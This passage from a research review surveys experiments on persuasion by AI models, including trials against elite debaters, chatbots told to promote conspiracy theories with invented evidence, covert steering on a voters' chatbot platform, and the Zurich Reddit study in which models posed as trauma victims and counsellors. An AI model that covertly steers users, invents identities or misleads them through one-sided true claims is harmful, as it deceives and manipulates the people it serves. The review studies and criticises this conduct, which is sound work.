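To estimate the methods' combined effect, the researchers used a statistical model to predict which combinations of model, training, instruction and personalization would work best. In the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, opinion moved by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 among people who had disagreed at first. The models made 22.5 claims per conversation in this group, and 30% were inaccurate. This amounts to almost seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in the average conversation.

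El-Sayed and colleagues' distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to apply here. A conversation full of evidence looks like rational persuasion, and most of these models had no instructions to deceive. But participants could not easily identify the seven false claims in a nine-minute chat.

### Whether facts help every model

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) also concluded that facts matter. They had voters talk with 12 models during elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and found that the conversations shifted political attitudes. They also tested conversations about a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, an issue that divided people less along party lines. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, a chatbot arguing for the measure raised support among sceptics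 by nearly 15 points, a larger effect than in the presidential race.

Lin and colleagues then barred a model from using facts and evidence, and it became less persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le point out in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) that such a ban may make a model worse at conversation in general. A person forbidden to mention any facts about housing would also argue badly about Mill Road, partly because they'd keep stopping to check themselves. To test whether the model lost persuasiveness because it lacked facts or because the ban disrupted its conversation, researchers could bar another group's model from something equally common but less useful for persuasion.

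Chen and colleagues' own two experiments tested seven models from four companies on 19,145 US participants. The topics were a $15 minimum wage and whether immigrants without legal status should pay the lower, in-state tuition rate at state colleges. Their main figures give the share of people who supported or opposed a policy, while those of Hackenburg and colleagues give average agreement, so the two sets cannot be compared.

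In the first experiment, conversations with the chatbots raised support for lower tuition by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a video from an earlier study. The chatbots had more time to make their case, typically writing over 600 words, so these results compare two ways of campaigning without holding the amount of argument equal.

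For the second experiment, in November 2025, Chen and colleagues assigned each model to argue against the participant's existing view. Some models had only a plain instruction to persuade, while others had the instruction to give facts that Hackenburg and colleagues had found most effective. The table gives the change in percentage points, averaged over both issues and both sides:

| Model | Plain instruction | Instruction to give facts | Both together |
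|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 11.8 |

Which model is most persuasive depends on the instruction, although Chen and colleagues give Claude that title. GPT-5 had the largest effect in the table with the plain instruction, but the smallest of the four models with the instruction to give facts. This drop is credible because GPT-4.1's effect fell similarly in the first experiment, from 17.1 to 12.7. The evidence that the instruction to give facts helps Claude and Grok is weaker, since both gained less than a point in that experiment.

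To find out why, Chen and colleagues had one model suggest what distinguished the conversations and another score 4,790 of them on ten strategies. GPT-5 with the plain instruction stood out for its calls to action, such as urging people to sign a petition or phone their state representative. Across all conversations, calls to action were associated with larger changes in opinion, and contradicting the person was associated with smaller ones. Citing sources and numbers made practically no difference.

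These are correlations across individual conversations, and the cause could run either way. A chatbot may suggest a petition because the person has started to agree, and argue back because they haven't. Hackenburg and colleagues' study provides stronger causal evidence that factual claims persuade people, because it compares randomly assigned instructions. But Chen and colleagues also assigned the two instructions at random and found no overall benefit from asking for facts. The simplest explanation for the difference is that facts help when they replace weaker material. The models of early 2025 made few factual claims unless instructed to, whereas statistics may have displaced something more effective in GPT-5's replies.

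Chen and colleagues also found larger effects when models argued for a policy than when they argued against it (26.2 versus 11.8 percentage points for Claude). Supporting the policy was the more liberal position on both issues, but this doesn't show that chatbots are better at liberal arguments, because they were trying to persuade different people in each case. Opponents of these policies may have held their views less firmly than supporters did.

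### The dispute over personalization

Some of the best-known warnings about persuasive AI concern personalization, which appeared to make a large difference in two influential studies summarized by Dalmiere and colleagues. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports four studies with 1,788 people. ChatGPT's messages about exercise, the environment and charity had more influence when they matched the reader's preferences. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people debated with GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds of persuasion were 81.2% higher than for a human debater without such information.

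An increase in odds from 1:1 to 1.812:1 corresponds to an increase in probability from 50% to 64.4%, which is the success rate the study reports. The comparison both replaces a human with a model and adds personal information, so isolating the effect of the information requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it.

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) and *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found little benefit from tailoring political messages. But small studies can miss a small benefit. The imagined Mill Road experiment, with 500 people in each group, had a margin of error of about three points either way, too wide to detect a benefit of half a point. Argyle and colleagues also found no advantage of conversation over a written message, although the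 much larger study by Hackenburg and colleagues later found one.

The larger study tested three forms of personalization. In the simplest, the model's prompt included the person's initial rating and their explanation of it. In the others, the researchers fine-tuned models or trained the reward model with this information plus nine other details, such as age, party and trust in AI. Personalization added an average of 0.43 points on top of 8.5, and no method added more than one point.

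An example helps explain why the gain from personalization is small. Suppose a town has equal numbers of tenants and homeowners. An argument about rents moves tenants by 9 points and homeowners by 7, while an argument about taxes does the reverse. Sending everyone the same argument would move the town by 8 points on average. Sending each person the more effective argument would move it by 9, and choosing correctly three times in four would move it by 8.5. The gain would be large only if people reacted very differently to the same argument. If the two effects were 15 and 1, perfect targeting would raise the average from 8 to 15. Hackenburg and colleagues take their result as a sign that such large differences are rare in politics.

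That conclusion holds best for the kind of conversation they tested. The unpersonalized models could still respond to what participants wrote during the chat, so the study measured only the value of knowing more in advance. After months of use, a chatbot might also have stored more about a person than the few facts in a questionnaire. Reactions may vary more when the subject is exercise or charity, as in the studies by Matz and colleagues. For political conversations with strangers, though, the evidence favours a small benefit from personalization, and a campaign with limited means would gain more from choosing its model and instruction well.

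The experiment by Dalmiere and colleagues adds little to this dispute because it had no unpersonalized texts for comparison. They personalized the texts from every model, partly because of Salvi and colleagues' result.

### What the results assume about attention

Survey experiments are better at comparing methods than at measuring the total effect of any one. Participants may guess what the researchers hope to find and adjust their answers, which would inflate the difference from the control group. But this would affect the groups that talked to differently steered models about equally, so it would largely cancel out when researchers compare them. Hackenburg and colleagues' sample didn't represent the British population, but they similarly expect the ranking of the methods to hold elsewhere, even if the absolute effects differ.

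This argument accounts for differences between people better than differences in attention. All the participants had agreed to take part for payment. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, they could stop after two turns and still receive the fee, but most went on much longer, so the conversations evidently held their interest. However, they had already set aside the time, and no other threads or messages competed for it. The typical participant in Chen and colleagues' second experiment wrote 68 words and received 757. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that long conversations full of information work best in a survey and may be the hardest to sustain elsewhere.

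The ranking could therefore change. Suppose that 30% of people who come across a plain reply on a forum finish it, that only 20% finish one packed with figures, and that a reply has no effect on people who don't finish it. Hackenburg and colleagues measured effects of 8.3 points for the basic instruction and 10.6 for the instruction to give facts. With those effects, the plain reply would move the average person who comes across it by 2.5 points, and the factual one by 2.1.

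## Survey experiments against human persuaders and with false or commercial aims

A moderator could ask volunteers to write calming replies, and a campaign could hire canvassers, so to know what a steered model adds, an operator has to compare it with people as well as with other models. Early experiments found models and people about equally persuasive. In the largest recent experiment, models were more persuasive than champion debaters. Other studies tested whether models are equally persuasive when used to mislead or sell.

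### From propaganda articles to rough parity

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, compared GPT-3 with working propagandists. They took six short articles from covert campaigns that journalists or researchers had traced to Iran or Russia. For each one, they gave GPT-3 one or two sentences stating the article's main point, along with three propaganda articles on other subjects as examples, and had it write three new articles on the topic.

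In December 2021, 8,221 US adults said whether they agreed with propaganda claims, such as the claim that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border. Agreement was 24.4% when respondents had read nothing on the topic, 43.5% after they read an article by GPT-3, and 47.4% after they read the original propaganda. Two of the 18 GPT-3 articles didn't make the intended claim, and leaving them out raised GPT-3's figure to 45.6%. Cleaning up the English in the prompt raised it to 46.4% without leaving out any articles.

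With the better prompts and the best of the three articles on each topic, agreement reached 52.7%, higher than for the originals. This figure is probably too high, because Goldstein and colleagues used the survey answers to pick the best articles. A propagandist wouldn't have those answers in advance, and an article can rank first of three partly by luck. Many readers had probably never thought about these claims before, which also makes large changes in opinion easier.

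*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled this experiment with six other studies, covering 17,422 participants in total. The models were more persuasive than people by 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is half a point.

The results behind the average differed a lot, and about three-quarters of the variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. The search for studies ended in May 2025, so the models were old. Of the 12 comparisons, five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven tested a single written message instead of a conversation. Two measured only how effective people thought a message was.

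Hölbling and colleagues also analysed the model, format and subject together, and found that results favoured AI much more in conversations than in single messages. However, the same analysis found GPT-3 more persuasive than GPT-4, which suggests that 12 results were too few to separate so many factors. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) suggests that later studies disagree with the meta-analysis because they test the newest models in live conversation.

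### Models against champion debaters

The main evidence that models persuade better than people comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions, chatted in writing with a person or a model without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, were instructed to give facts and evidence, the instruction that had done best in the 2025 comparison of 19 models. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about a neutral topic.

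The researchers sought out strong human opponents. They held a four-round persuasion tournament for 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which policies to argue, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, plus a bonus for each conversation. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

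| Human persuaders | Number | Effect (points) | Models' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a practice tool. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, which could be chance. The AI's lead of 4.1 points in the table uses only the models in the coaching experiment. Measured the same way, its lead before coaching was 6.0 points.

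Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect for each of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments, and even the most persuasive reached 9.9 points, four points below the models. Among participants who had opposed the policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group.

### The speed and length test

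The debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each, while the models wrote 294 words and began to answer in under a second. To find out how much these differences mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI that had to match the debaters' message length and speed.

Slowing the models down was simple, but they obeyed word limits only loosely. The researchers therefore set a new limit each day:

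next target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already held. If E is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of its conversations, the new target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words, which would bring the final average back to 51.

Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The models' advantage in this study therefore came from how much they could write in the time available. The limits cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, which fits the earlier finding that instructions producing more claims tend to persuade more. Participants' ratings of the arguments' strength and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, and their sense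 of being understood fell by 7.

The test changed speed and length together, so it can't show which matters more. It also left the two sides slightly unequal. Conversations with the limited AI averaged 6.4 turns and those with coached debaters 4.7, so the AI still wrote more in total, about 350 words to the debaters' 280. Rules against pasting in text or typing before the other person had replied also slowed the debaters down, whereas a real campaign could give its staff prepared answers.

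Even so, a model that matches coached champions while writing only 55 words at a time is a strong persuader. The result suggests that on Mill Road, where most people would write and read short posts, one AI reply would be about as persuasive as one by a very good human writer. The operator's advantage would then be the number of replies the model could write.

### Donations and effects after several months

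The fourth experiment used money because participants give up nothing when they change a rating. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, they chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 canvassers, or with a model about another topic. The canvassers' firm had collected more than £800,000 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023.

Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. After talking to Claude, more people donated, and donors gave more. Claude had instructions to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves.

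The canvassers had to work in writing, so participants couldn't see or hear them, and the participants were giving away money they had only just received. A monthly donation from a bank account would be a harder test. The effect also seems to have been short-lived. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave people another £1 and found no detectable effect of the earlier conversation with Claude or the canvassers.

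Changes in political attitudes lasted a little better. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 people again after five to ten months. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The models still led by 1.5 points (95% interval 0.5 to 2.4), but most of their original advantage had gone. A campaign that held its conversations the week before an election would therefore benefit far more than one that held them months earlier.

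### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

People can reasonably disagree about which side is right in all these political conversations, but a quiz has correct answers, so it can show whether a model persuades better when it argues for the truth. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people ten questions with two possible answers each. Some people worked alone. The others chatted with a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer to each question, as were the human persuaders. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answers they argued for.

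| Persuader | Correct when it argued for the right answer | Correct when it argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude had a larger effect than human persuaders, whether it argued for correct or incorrect answers. It lowered accuracy by 15 points when arguing for incorrect answers and raised it by 12 when arguing for correct ones. This difference doesn't mean that lies are more persuasive, because people who already get 70% right can gain at most 30 points but can lose up to 70.

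On the first quiz question, people followed Claude's advice about 13 percentage points more often than they followed human persuaders' advice, but this lead shrank by about a point with each question. Most of the decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. When quiz takers stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer despite Claude's arguments, they followed its later advice less often (60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%). The same experience with a human persuader made no difference. A deceptive chatbot may therefore be most persuasive when each person uses it only once, or when people can't check what it told them.

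A second experiment with a different model, DeepSeek v3, gave weaker results. Overall, people followed the model about as often as they had followed the human persuaders, but they followed it somewhat more often when it argued for wrong answers (34.7% against 28.2%). Liu and colleagues didn't recruit new human persuaders for this experiment, so they compared DeepSeek with those from the first.

They link the models' success to words that express total confidence, such as "completely". This probably doesn't explain their success in general, because the models in Hackenburg and colleagues' study used fewer such words than their human opponents and still won.

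### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports the best-known honest use of these methods. Each of 2,190 participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it to GPT-4 Turbo, which answered that evidence point by point. Belief fell by about 20% of its starting level, for example from 80 out of 100 to 64. The effect was still there two months later, and it appeared even among people whose belief was deeply entrenched. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false.

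Chatbots' ability to reduce conspiracy beliefs doesn't seem to depend on people having any special respect for AI. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the conversations worked even when people thought they were talking to a human. A separate team, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), concluded in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that chatbots reduce such beliefs despite being recognizable as AI, not because of it. However, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) reports that ChatGPT was worse at correcting misconceptions about economics when people saw it as politically biased.

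### Arguing people into them

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested how well a model could argue both for and against conspiracy theories. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. Because participants started out undecided, their belief could move about equally far either way, which made the two directions comparable. An automated fact-check in the first three experiments rated 91% of the theories as false.

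The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o in which further training had removed nearly all safeguards. Average belief in the theory started at about 55 out of 100. It rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it. The difference between the sizes of these effects could be due to chance. The standard GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place, had almost the same effects, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. It also complied just as readily, arguing for the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to.

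In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It remained about as good at reducing belief (11.0 points), but its power to increase belief fell by roughly two-thirds. The fourth experiment used newer models with permission to invent evidence. The table shows what happened when the instruction was to promote the theory:

| Model | Argued for the theory | False claims | Change in belief (points) |
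|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 97% | 26.5% | +13.6 |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 22.8% | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 85% | 5.9% | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

The accuracy instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations, GPT-4o stopped arguing for the theory, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. Where the model did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64% as large as the ordinary GPT-4o's.

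GPT-5.2 went further without any such instruction. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations where it was told to promote it, and refused outright in another 15.6%. This shows that a company can build a capable model that resists such use. The other three companies' models mostly promoted the theory as instructed.

Making more false claims didn't make a model more persuasive. Gemini's share of false claims was more than twice Claude's, and it moved belief less, although the two models differ in many other ways. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the two versions of GPT-4o without the accuracy instruction raised belief by about 11 points. They could do this by selecting and arranging true statements to suggest something false, which researchers call paltering and which a sentence-by-sentence fact-check would miss. The campaigner's true but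 one-sided building figure on Mill Road would be an example.

Honesty had some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Arguing for the theory mostly persuaded people that it might have some merit.

Corrections were also effective. After each promoting conversation, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second chat rebutted its false claims. One participant, who was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, went from a belief score of 49 to 99 during the first conversation and down to 10 after the second. In the first experiment, the correction lowered average belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. But participants received the correction immediately and had to read it, and the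 researchers admitted the deception. People misled by a covert operation would rarely receive such a correction.

Costello and colleagues also asked people in the fourth experiment to draft a social media post about their theory and say how likely they would be to share it. After a conversation against the theory, the share who would post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. Conversations promoting the theory had much less effect. The share who would post in favour rose by 8 or 9 points with Claude and Grok, and that rise could be due to chance. People may worry about embarrassing themselves with a claim they only half believe. If they behave the same way with real posts, a covert operation couldn't count on the people it persuades to spread its message.

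### Sponsored books

Shops have a commercial reason to steer chatbots. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who read e-books to choose one to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. For each person, the program picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored". Some people used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models.

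| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but neutrally described | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

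People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Moving from a search page to a chatbot with no instruction to persuade (second row) made no clear difference, but adding that instruction more than doubled the share of people who chose a sponsored book. The five models were about equally persuasive.

The detection score is the share of books a person named as promoted that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scores zero. Most people did not notice any bias. Of those who used the chatbot that simply tried to persuade, 22% reported bias, and they were usually right about which books it had favoured.

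The "Sponsored" labels and the warning reduced the share by 5.7 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. The reported standard errors imply a 95% interval from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of about 1. Labels may help somewhat, but most of the effect remained. This comparison is also a little weaker than the others because the groups with and without labels took part in separate experiments a few weeks apart.

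Hiding the attempt made the chatbot less persuasive because it had to give up some of its techniques. The openly persuasive version praised sponsored books, connected them with what the reader had said and wrote 67 more words about them than about the others. It also attached warnings to the other books or described them flatly. Across conversations, these last two techniques best predicted whether someone would choose a sponsored book. But the models picked their own techniques, so this doesn't prove that the techniques caused the choices.

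At the end, participants could swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no clear difference between the groups. Telling people which books were sponsored lowered this share by only about 5 percentage points in the groups whose chatbot had tried to persuade them. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created real interest in the books. But most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, so they can't have cared much which one they got. People spending their own money on a laptop or a pension would probably be harder for a chatbot to redirect.

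## Field experiments on persuasion in ordinary use

The survey experiments presented participants with an argument, but in ordinary use people can ignore one. They use chatbots for tasks such as planning a trip or checking a bill, and they scroll past most of what strangers write on a forum.

### Eight weeks with a chatbot that took sides

The most direct test ran from August to September 2026 on a chatbot that Velez and colleagues built themselves. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 people signed up. The chatbot could search the web and hold spoken conversations, and new users could bring along the instructions and preferences they had given another chatbot. After four weeks of getting used to it, 3,160 people entered the experiment in three groups:

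- **Covert argument (1,422 people).** A hidden instruction told the chatbot to argue against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everybody.
- **No argument (1,106 people).** The chatbot had no such instruction.
- **One open conversation (632 people).** These people used the unmodified chatbot for eight weeks. In the final survey, another chatbot openly argued against their view.

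Under the covert instruction, the chatbot had to wait until a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes or a similar subject, then add only one or two sentences about basic income, at most once per conversation. Participants received $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

The researchers chose basic income because they expected it to be an easy topic for persuasion. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it follows naturally from talk about work or money. Everyday money and work topics came up in 4.5% of conversations on the platform, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion.

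Even so, after five weeks the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the covert group. The researchers had expected nearly everyone to see a mention, so they changed the platform for all three groups. On 9 September they added an economics story to the daily news digest, and a week later they put suggested questions about money and the economy on the home page. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen at least one mention. Without the changes, reaching that share would have taken about 11 more weeks. The chatbot raised the subject in about 3.4% of the group's 92,308 conversations, roughly twice per person.

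| Compared with people who heard no argument | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| 95% interval | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |
| Chatbot seemed to be trying to persuade (standard deviations) | 0.13 | 1.55 |

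The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. It is statistically significant at the usual threshold only under a one-sided test, which the researchers had announced in advance.

### Why the covert arguments did so little

Rare exposure explains only part of the gap. Among people who answered the final survey, about half had ever had a conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. If those conversations had worked as well as the open one, which moved people by 0.36 standard deviations, the covert group as a whole would have moved by about 0.18. Velez and colleagues divide the group's actual shift by the share of people the arguments reached, and estimate that the arguments moved those people by 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

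The covert arguments were also short, and people read them while busy with something else. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences about basic income came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the open chat. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings each person would give the chatbot. The top third had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average and the bottom third 0.78, but the top third's views shifted no more than the bottom third's. Both numbers are small, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of dozens of such conversations.

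The timing favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, when many of the covert remarks were already weeks old. They had planned a second survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. As a result, nobody knows how much of the open conversation's effect lasted. In Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of 19 models, a little over a third of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. At that rate, the open conversation's effect would shrink from 0.36 to about 0.13, still almost four times the covert effect.

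An earlier test on the same platform shows that a hidden instruction can change attitudes when researchers choose the topic. In July, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. With some participants, chosen at random, the chatbot had a secret instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health. With the others, it had an instruction to be balanced. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations. The difference was 0.10 after three weeks and 0.03 after nine weeks, and the last figure could be chance. The researchers hadn't preregistered this test. The instruction was also much more forceful than the later one, since it told the chatbot to avoid mentioning harms unless asked and to steer web searches towards favourable evidence. The test therefore doesn't show that one or two passing sentences would have changed attitudes in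 the later experiment if they had come up more often.

A determined company might persuade people more effectively than this experiment did. It could train a model to persuade as well as instruct it to, or have it draw on slanted sources. The effect may also have been limited because participants had used the chatbot for only four weeks and the consent form had warned them that they might see persuasive material. Other features probably made persuasion easier. Participants were paid for their conversations, the home page encouraged them to discuss the economy, and the experiment tested only one issue, on which people tend not to hold firm opinions. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a polarized issue or in a prominent election.

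The covert group rated the chatbot as 0.12 standard deviations more biased, and their willingness to recommend it and to keep using it was 0.11 standard deviations lower on each measure, although they sent about as many messages as everyone else. A company whose chatbot argued harder would presumably lose more goodwill.

### The secret experiment on r/changemyview

The Reddit forum r/changemyview, where people ask to have their views challenged, keeps its own record of persuasion. If a comment changes the poster's mind, even partly, the poster awards it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted replies written by language models there without telling anybody. Their unpublished draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how a program assigned each post at random to one of three kinds of reply:

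- **Generic.** The model saw only the post.
- **Personalized.** Another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The model writing the reply received these guesses along with the post.
- **Community style.** A version of GPT-4o wrote the reply after fine-tuning on comments that had earned deltas.

For each post, the program generated 16 drafts, had a language model judge them in a knockout tournament, and posted the winner after a delay, usually about 15 minutes.

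| Author of the reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized model | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic model | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Community-style model | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The comparison between the three models is more useful, because posts were randomly assigned to the different kinds of reply. Guessing the poster's traits made no clear difference, which is consistent with the small benefit of personalization in survey experiments. Imitating successful comments seems to have made the replies less persuasive.

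The comparison with people is much weaker. The researchers excluded posts that were later deleted, which reduced the sample from 1,061 posts to 478. If none of the deleted posts had produced a delta, and deletions were equally common in each group, the personalized model's rate would have been about 8% instead of 18%. Human users also chose which posts to answer, and few would have written 16 drafts. In *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* (2025), Alpert and Adams add that the researchers didn't control for other bots, so some of the posters they persuaded may also have been language models. Posters also award deltas publicly, on a forum that exists to reward changes of mind, and nobody asked them later what they thought.

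The models could also claim experiences they never had. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators released with Reddit's permission. The model claimed an identity, such as a profession or nationality, in 43% of them and appealed to personal experience in 65%. The identity figure rises to 67% if it includes comments that referred to the identity of the reader or another group, though this measure is broad enough to count a mention of "teenagers". An honest human writer can't invent a relevant life story for every thread, so some of the models' advantage may have come from lying. The archive doesn't record which model or condition produced each comment, so it can't be used to test this.

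The draft was an interim report, and other sources give different counts. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, or about 8 deltas per 100 comments. The researchers also wrote that no user had suspected AI. But according to Alpert and Adams, Reddit removed 21 of the 34 accounts, so the comments drew more notice than that claim suggests.

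### Objections to the Reddit experiment and the researchers' reply

In *META* (2025), the CMV Mod Team told the forum's users about the experiment and said it would have refused permission. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments. The models had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. According to the moderators, the university's ethics commission had authorized arguments based on people's values, and the researchers switched to personalized arguments without consulting it again.

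The commission had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding, according to a university statement in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The same article reproduces the prompt for guessing users' traits, in which the researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent.

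The researchers replied that posters on this forum ask for arguments against their views, that a member of the team had read every comment before it was posted, and that the question was important enough to justify breaking the rules. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes their note to the moderators. In a Reddit comment quoted in The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025), they added that "an unaware setting was necessary" to test persuasion realistically. The university at first defended publication, calling the risks minimal, but gave the lead researcher a formal warning. After Reddit announced legal demands, the researchers decided not to publish. They later apologized, as Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) reports.

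The argument that the study had to be hidden has some force, since people who know that a reply is part of an experiment may read it differently. But researchers can tell people about a study without revealing its details. Velez and colleagues obtained consent with a general warning about persuasive information and kept the topic and the instruction secret. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without deceiving anyone there. That method avoids the harm but can't show whether the original posters would have changed their minds. The defense that posters had asked for arguments is less convincing, because they hadn't asked anyone to profile them or tell them false stories about abuse.

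Some of the people harmed never received an AI reply. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether users would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could function without that trust.

### AI text messages in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections used AI to start conversations with voters. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes bots that companies trained to sound like a candidate. The bots text thousands of voters at once and record what each one wants from a representative, which the campaign can use in later messages.

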